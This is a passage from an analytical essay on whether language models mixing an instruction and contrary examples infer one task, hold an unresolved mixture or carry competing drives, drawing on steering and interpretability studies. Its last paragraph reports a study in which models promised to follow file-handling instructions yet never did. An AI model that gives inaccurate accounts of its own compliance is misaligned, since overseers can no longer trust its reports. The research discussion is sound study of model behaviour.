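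The argument still works under the weaker premise that the prompt largely determines the weights and that evidence for a task tends to raise its weight. But an odd set of weights could then come from either poor weighing of evidence or some other process.

### Nothing within the pass selects a task

This premise is the hardest to test because selection comes in degrees. Suppose two tasks have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the middle layers, and their answers have output probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The odds have grown from 1.5:1 to 19:1, so the later layers have nearly selected one task. If the output probabilities were still 0.6 and 0.4, the later layers would not have favored either task further.

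To measure this, researchers would need both the internal weights and the output probabilities for the same prompt. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues steered, the output nearly matches the internal weights. Nobody appears to have made the comparison in a pretrained model given a mixed prompt.

The layer-by-layer probabilities from the study of conflicting examples are the nearest substitute. The two operators were about equally probable when they first appeared, and by the last layer shown the correct one was only 1.8 times as probable as the other. The researchers still call the late layers a phase of "conflict resolution", in which certain attention heads reduce their support for the correct operator once a corrupted example is present. But a head that only added up evidence would do the same. Masking a small number of these heads and of earlier, position-biased ones improved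 performance by over 10%, which shows that the heads affect performance but not that they select one operator over the other.

### Competing drives require more than this

Having two weighted tasks is not enough to satisfy the tests of removal, suppression, persistence and ownership. The network that Xiong and colleagues built by hand shows that weighted tasks can exist without competing. The premise fails only if a drive is loosely defined as anything that raises a token's score, and that definition would make almost every forward pass a conflict.

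A mixture could also contain competing drives. The four premises establish that a state can be neither single-task inference nor conflict. To show that a particular model was in such a state when it printed "Rome", researchers would also need to look for suppression in that model and find none.

### Perhaps the model inferred one mixed rule

A defender of single-task inference can reply that the model inferred one task, which was to give either the capital or the language at random. The spread of probability would then be the correct output for that task.

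The reply is implausible for ambiguous prompts. Tong and colleagues use the example "Japan -> Tokyo, France -> Paris, USA ->". Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so "Washington" and "New York" are both reasonable. Even if a model divides its probability between them, the prompt gives no reason to think that the list mixes two rules. If the examples are "Australia -> Sydney" and "Turkey -> Istanbul", "name the capital" no longer fits, and uncertainty about which task applies should nearly disappear.

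Mixed prompts are harder because a mixed rule does describe them. As the six-against-four example showed, belief in a mixed rule and uncertainty about which single task applies lead to different probabilities when the examples are uneven. The claim that the model inferred a mixed rule is therefore testable, provided that it implies something definite about how the model responds to other prompts or represents the rule. Otherwise the claim fits any result, because any set of output probabilities can be described as the "task" of drawing an answer with those probabilities. Single-task inference would then be true of every forward pass, whatever happened inside the network.

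### Perhaps there is no fact about which tasks are active

The same output can come from different sets of tasks. Suppose a model is given "Italy" and assigns 0.46 to "Rome", 0.46 to "Italian" and 0.08 to "Italy". It could be blending two tasks equally, each of which gives 0.90 to its own answer, 0.02 to the other task's answer and 0.08 to repeating "Italy". It could also be blending three tasks that always give their own answer, with weights of 0.46 for naming the capital, 0.46 for naming the language and 0.08 for copying the query. These three probabilities alone don't determine whether copying is an active task.

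The best reply is to look inside the network. When Yan and colleagues steered small transformers, the correct task vectors worked and relabelled ones in the same plane did not, which is evidence for one description of the mixture over others. This test is possible only if researchers can change the activations and the network has task vectors. The model trained on strings of brackets predicted them almost perfectly without any compact task state, so it may make no sense to ask what weight a task had in that model.

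A further difficulty is that a model might not combine instructions and examples into a single set of weights. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that function vectors from the two kinds of prompt depended on different, partly overlapping model components, and that adding an instruction's vector to one from examples brought benefits that the example vector alone did not. Yang and colleagues found more in common between the two. They averaged the outputs of a task's lexical task heads, using either instructions or examples, and inserted the averages into prompts that contained only a query. Both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task did not.

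Both results could be true of the same model, since they concern different heads. The language task might then have two weights, one that depends mostly on the instruction and one that both kinds of prompt affect. The model would still be mixing tasks, but a single weight for each task would describe the mixture poorly.

### Perhaps the mixture is only a stage

Both rival accounts allow for a mixture partway through the pass. A network that infers one task may need several layers to rule out the others, and if tasks compete, at least two must be active before one prevails. Finding two tasks active in the middle layers therefore doesn't favour the unresolved mixture over either account.

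Evidence from the end of the pass is more useful because no layers remain in which the network could settle on one task. If "Rome" and "Italian" both have substantial probability at that point, the sampler chooses between them. A defender of single-task inference can say that inference continues into the next pass, as it does after the model has written "cent". But this concedes that the first pass ended without settling on a task, since the model settles on French only after the sampler has picked a French word.

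The objection is stronger for models that write out reasoning before they answer. Such a model may run thousands of forward passes before it prints "Rome", and may first write "The examples give capitals, so I will give the capital." By the time it answers, only one task may still be active. A mixture in an earlier pass would be real, but it would be a stage in the longer process that produced the answer.

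### Perhaps it happens only in toy tasks

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with one-word answers and from models that are small or several generations old. The study of conflicting examples used four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Harder tasks may also work differently. Li and Campbell found that models spread their task representations over more positions when a task required tracking a changing state or chaining several subtasks.

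In reply, one good example is enough to show that an unresolved mixture is possible, and a toy task can provide it. Current language models still end each pass with a probability for every token, so nothing in that design forces them to select a task. But this doesn't show how often mixtures occur. Training a model to follow instructions might make its output so decisive that substantial mixtures become rare.

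*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes work by Camassa and Shiller, who found that models can stop following an instruction and start following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction. Standard capability benchmarks did not predict well which models would switch. The objection therefore limits how far anyone can generalise about whether current models mix tasks.

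### Fifty to one against three to one

Suppose the prompt begins with the instruction "Give the main language of each country", but the examples after it give capitals. The instruction favours the language task by 50 to 1, and each example favours the capital task by 3 to 1. If the two tasks were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the capital task after $n$ examples are $3^n/50$.

| Contrary examples | Odds for "capital" | Probability of "capital" |
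|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 50 | 6% |
| 2 | 9 to 50 | 15% |
| 3 | 27 to 50 | 35% |
| 4 | 81 to 50 | 62% |
| 5 | 243 to 50 | 83% |
| 6 | 729 to 50 | 94% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 50 | 99% |

The output is a substantial mixture only over a narrow range of example counts. Going from 10% to 90% requires the odds to grow by a factor of 81, which takes exactly four examples if each one multiplies the odds by 3. A stronger instruction shifts this range but leaves it four examples wide. If the instruction set the initial odds at a million to one, the crossover would come at about 12.6 examples instead of 3.6.

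Stronger examples narrow the band. If each example favored "capital" by 99 to 1, as for the learner with 1% slips, the probability of "capital" would be 2% with no examples, 66% with one and 99.5% with two. A researcher who tested this model with zero, five and ten examples would never see a mixture and might conclude that the model always infers a single task.

An early test, the Pattern Match Suppression task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), similarly used prompts that contained a repeating pattern and an instruction to break it. All the tested models did poorly. In most model families, the smallest versions sometimes succeeded and the larger ones never did, though GPT-4 was among the few large models with any success. The researchers suggest that small models may be worse at picking up the pattern. In the example here, that would make each contrary example weaker evidence. If each one favored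 "capital" by 1.5 to 1, six of them would give it a probability of 19% instead of 94%.

The curve in the table has another possible cause. In logarithms, the odds for "capital" are

$$\log(\text{odds}) = -3.91 + 1.10\,n.$$

A learner that weighs evidence gets this formula from Bayes' rule. But the log-odds of two tokens are also the difference between their logits, so two processes unrelated to evidence would produce the same curve if the instruction added 3.91 to the logit of "Italian" and each contrary example added 1.10 to the logit of "Rome". A perfect fit to the table would therefore not show whether the model was weighing evidence or only adding to competing logits.

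### Context and steering add in the same way

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this kind of addition in a pretrained model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions with a particular persona's answers. Of the five main personas, three had narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits, and two were nihilists. The model's training discourages such answers, so its default behaviour acted like the instruction in the geography example.

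The researchers also steered the model. They subtracted the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set, and added a multiple $m$ of the difference to the residual stream. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona after $N$ examples is

$$\log(\text{odds}) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

$b$ is the model's starting preference, $a$ is the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the examples. The exponent discounts later examples, so the hundredth adds less than the first. The geography example is a special case with $b=-3.91$, $\gamma=1.10$, no discount and no steering.

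Bigelow and colleagues fitted these four numbers to the model's average behaviour. The formula's predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before it favoured the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

The discount affects how often a mixture should occur. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 in the geography example, the crossover would move from 3.6 examples to about 12.7, and the narrow band where the probability of "capital" is between 10% and 90% would widen to run from 3 examples to 30. A steering vector as strong as one undiscounted example would then lower the crossover from 12.7 examples to 6.6, replacing about six examples.

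Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and the examples as evidence. The formula fits a contest of pushes equally well, with $am$ as one more push. But the additive pattern is evidence against some kinds of contest. For example, if a strong push towards the persona made the examples less effective, the curves for different steering strengths would differ by more than a shift.

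The good fit is also weak evidence for mixtures in single passes, because an average over many questions can rise smoothly even if the model switches abruptly on each one. The experiments compared only the persona and its absence. A test with only two possible answers can't show whether the rise of one suppresses the other or merely outweighs it, because that requires unrelated tokens for comparison. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, stopped having the predicted effect when it was very strong, and had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The other two models for which the researchers report similar results had 7 and 9 billion parameters.

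### Instructions as evidence about the task

The 50-to-1 figure treats an instruction as evidence, much as an example is evidence. Tong and colleagues make this idea exact. They assume that each task $t$ produces instructions with certain probabilities, so a task posterior after an instruction $i$ and $N$ examples satisfies

$$P(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(t)\; P(i \mid t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(x_n, y_n \mid t).$$

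The query's factor cancels because it is the same for every task here. The instruction contributes one factor in total, and each example adds another. Tong and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor's error shrinks exponentially with $N$ if the examples can distinguish the tasks. A real model's error also includes a term for how far the model departs from the ideal predictor.

On this account, enough consistent contrary examples always override a single instruction. In an earlier paper, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), the same three researchers, Tong, Zeng and Zhang, proved that the influence of a prompt's wording generally fades exponentially as examples accumulate, except when different examples come with different incorrect instructions.

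Instructions that training never paired with the right task cause a technical problem. If nobody in the training data ever wrote "Give the main language" above a list of capitals, that instruction has zero probability under the capital task, and Bayes' rule would keep the task's posterior at zero after any number of examples. Tong and colleagues avoid this by extending the model's scores smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, which makes the ratio between the tasks finite. They state that the training data alone don't determine this ratio. The 50 to 1 ratio in the example is also an assumption of this kind.

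If someone copies one instruction into every line of a list, the copies count as a single piece of evidence, whereas instructions written by a different person for each line would count separately. Suppose each line independently carried an instruction that favoured "language" by 50 to 1 and an example that favoured "capital" by 3 to 1. Each line would favour "language" by about 17 to 1 overall, so the examples would never outweigh the instructions, however many lines were added.

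Tong and colleagues tested the difference on Qwen3-235B-A22B, with up to 50 examples of three-digit addition. The answer was always the sum, but the symbol between the numbers was either always a plus sign, always a multiplication sign, or a wrong symbol chosen at random for each example. They measured how much each additional example changed the log-probability of each correct digit. The log-probability hardly changed with plus signs. With multiplication signs, the changes were large at first and then faded. With random wrong symbols, large jumps continued even after many examples.

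This result supports the distinction between consistent and varying instructions, and it comes from a much larger model than most of the other evidence does. It doesn't show what the model did with the rival task, because the researchers tracked only the digits of the correct sum. To support a mixed-task reading, they would also need to measure the probability of the product while the multiplication signs still had an effect.

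Researchers could test whether a model weighs an instruction as evidence or is simply pushed towards a task by it. They could state the language instruction once or paste the same sentence five times, then compare the log-odds for "language". If the model weighs evidence and recognises the copies as copies, the log-odds should barely change. If each occurrence adds to a push, they should rise with every copy. Neither result would be conclusive. A model that weighs evidence might still respond to the copies, because people repeat instructions for emphasis, and a push could stop growing once it reached a ceiling.

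### A model that breaks an instruction it can restate

A model might answer "Rome" and then, when asked what the instruction was, correctly reply that it should have given the main language. This reply doesn't show that the model was in inner conflict when it answered "Rome", because restating an instruction is a different task with a different query. The model can copy or paraphrase the sentence from the prompt even if the language task had almost no weight when it answered the question about Italy. A correct restatement is therefore compatible with all three accounts, which differ on what happened in the pass that produced "Rome".

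| Account | Probability of "Italian" in that pass | Effect of deleting one contrary example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task inference | Close to zero, because the model had settled on capitals | None, or a complete switch to languages |
| Unresolved mixture | About equal to the language task's weight | A gradual shift that depends on the strength of the example |
| Competing drives | High or low, depending on the gap between the pushes | A shift that depends on how much the example strengthened the push for "Rome" |

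With four contrary examples in the geography prompt, the mixture account predicts that the model will answer "Italian" 38% of the time, or 65% if one of them is deleted. With eight, it predicts "Italian" less than 1% of the time, which few experiments could distinguish from single-task inference. The two accounts are therefore easier to tell apart using prompts near the crossover.

The competing drives account does not predict a distinctive probability, so it needs other evidence, such as suppression relative to unrelated tokens. The geography example would also do badly on the ownership test. Without any contrary examples, the model would give the capital only 2% of the time, so the tendency to answer "Rome" comes almost entirely from the prompt.

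A model may fail to follow an instruction for reasons that none of the three accounts describes. Yang and colleagues found that a model sometimes failed because the right task was too weak to overcome ordinary word association. When asked to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the film's title instead of "Dodge". This error could have happened without a second task being active. The researchers corrected some of the failed answers by strengthening the outputs of the right task's heads.

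The model may also have understood the instruction differently. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* uses prompts in which an instruction redefines a word and one sentence follows it, and varies how that sentence relates to the redefinition. The later sentence could change how the model interprets the instruction, which is different from failing to comply. Asking the model to apply the instruction to new cases would test this better than asking it to repeat the instruction, because it could repeat the instruction word for word while applying another meaning.

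In longer tasks, a model may promise to follow an instruction instead of restating it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports tests in which six models were told how to work through a set of 50 files. In 60 sessions without added pressure, the models agreed to the instruction at least 90% of the time on average and never followed it. If every session had the same independent chance of compliance, 0 in 60 would suggest a chance below about 5%. That doesn't look like an even mixture of obeying and disobeying, but a session involves many forward passes, and its outcome doesn't reveal how the two were weighted in any one of them. The paper attributes the result to training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does. If that is right, training shaped the promise and the later behaviour separately, and the model could produce both without the two ever competing in the same pass.
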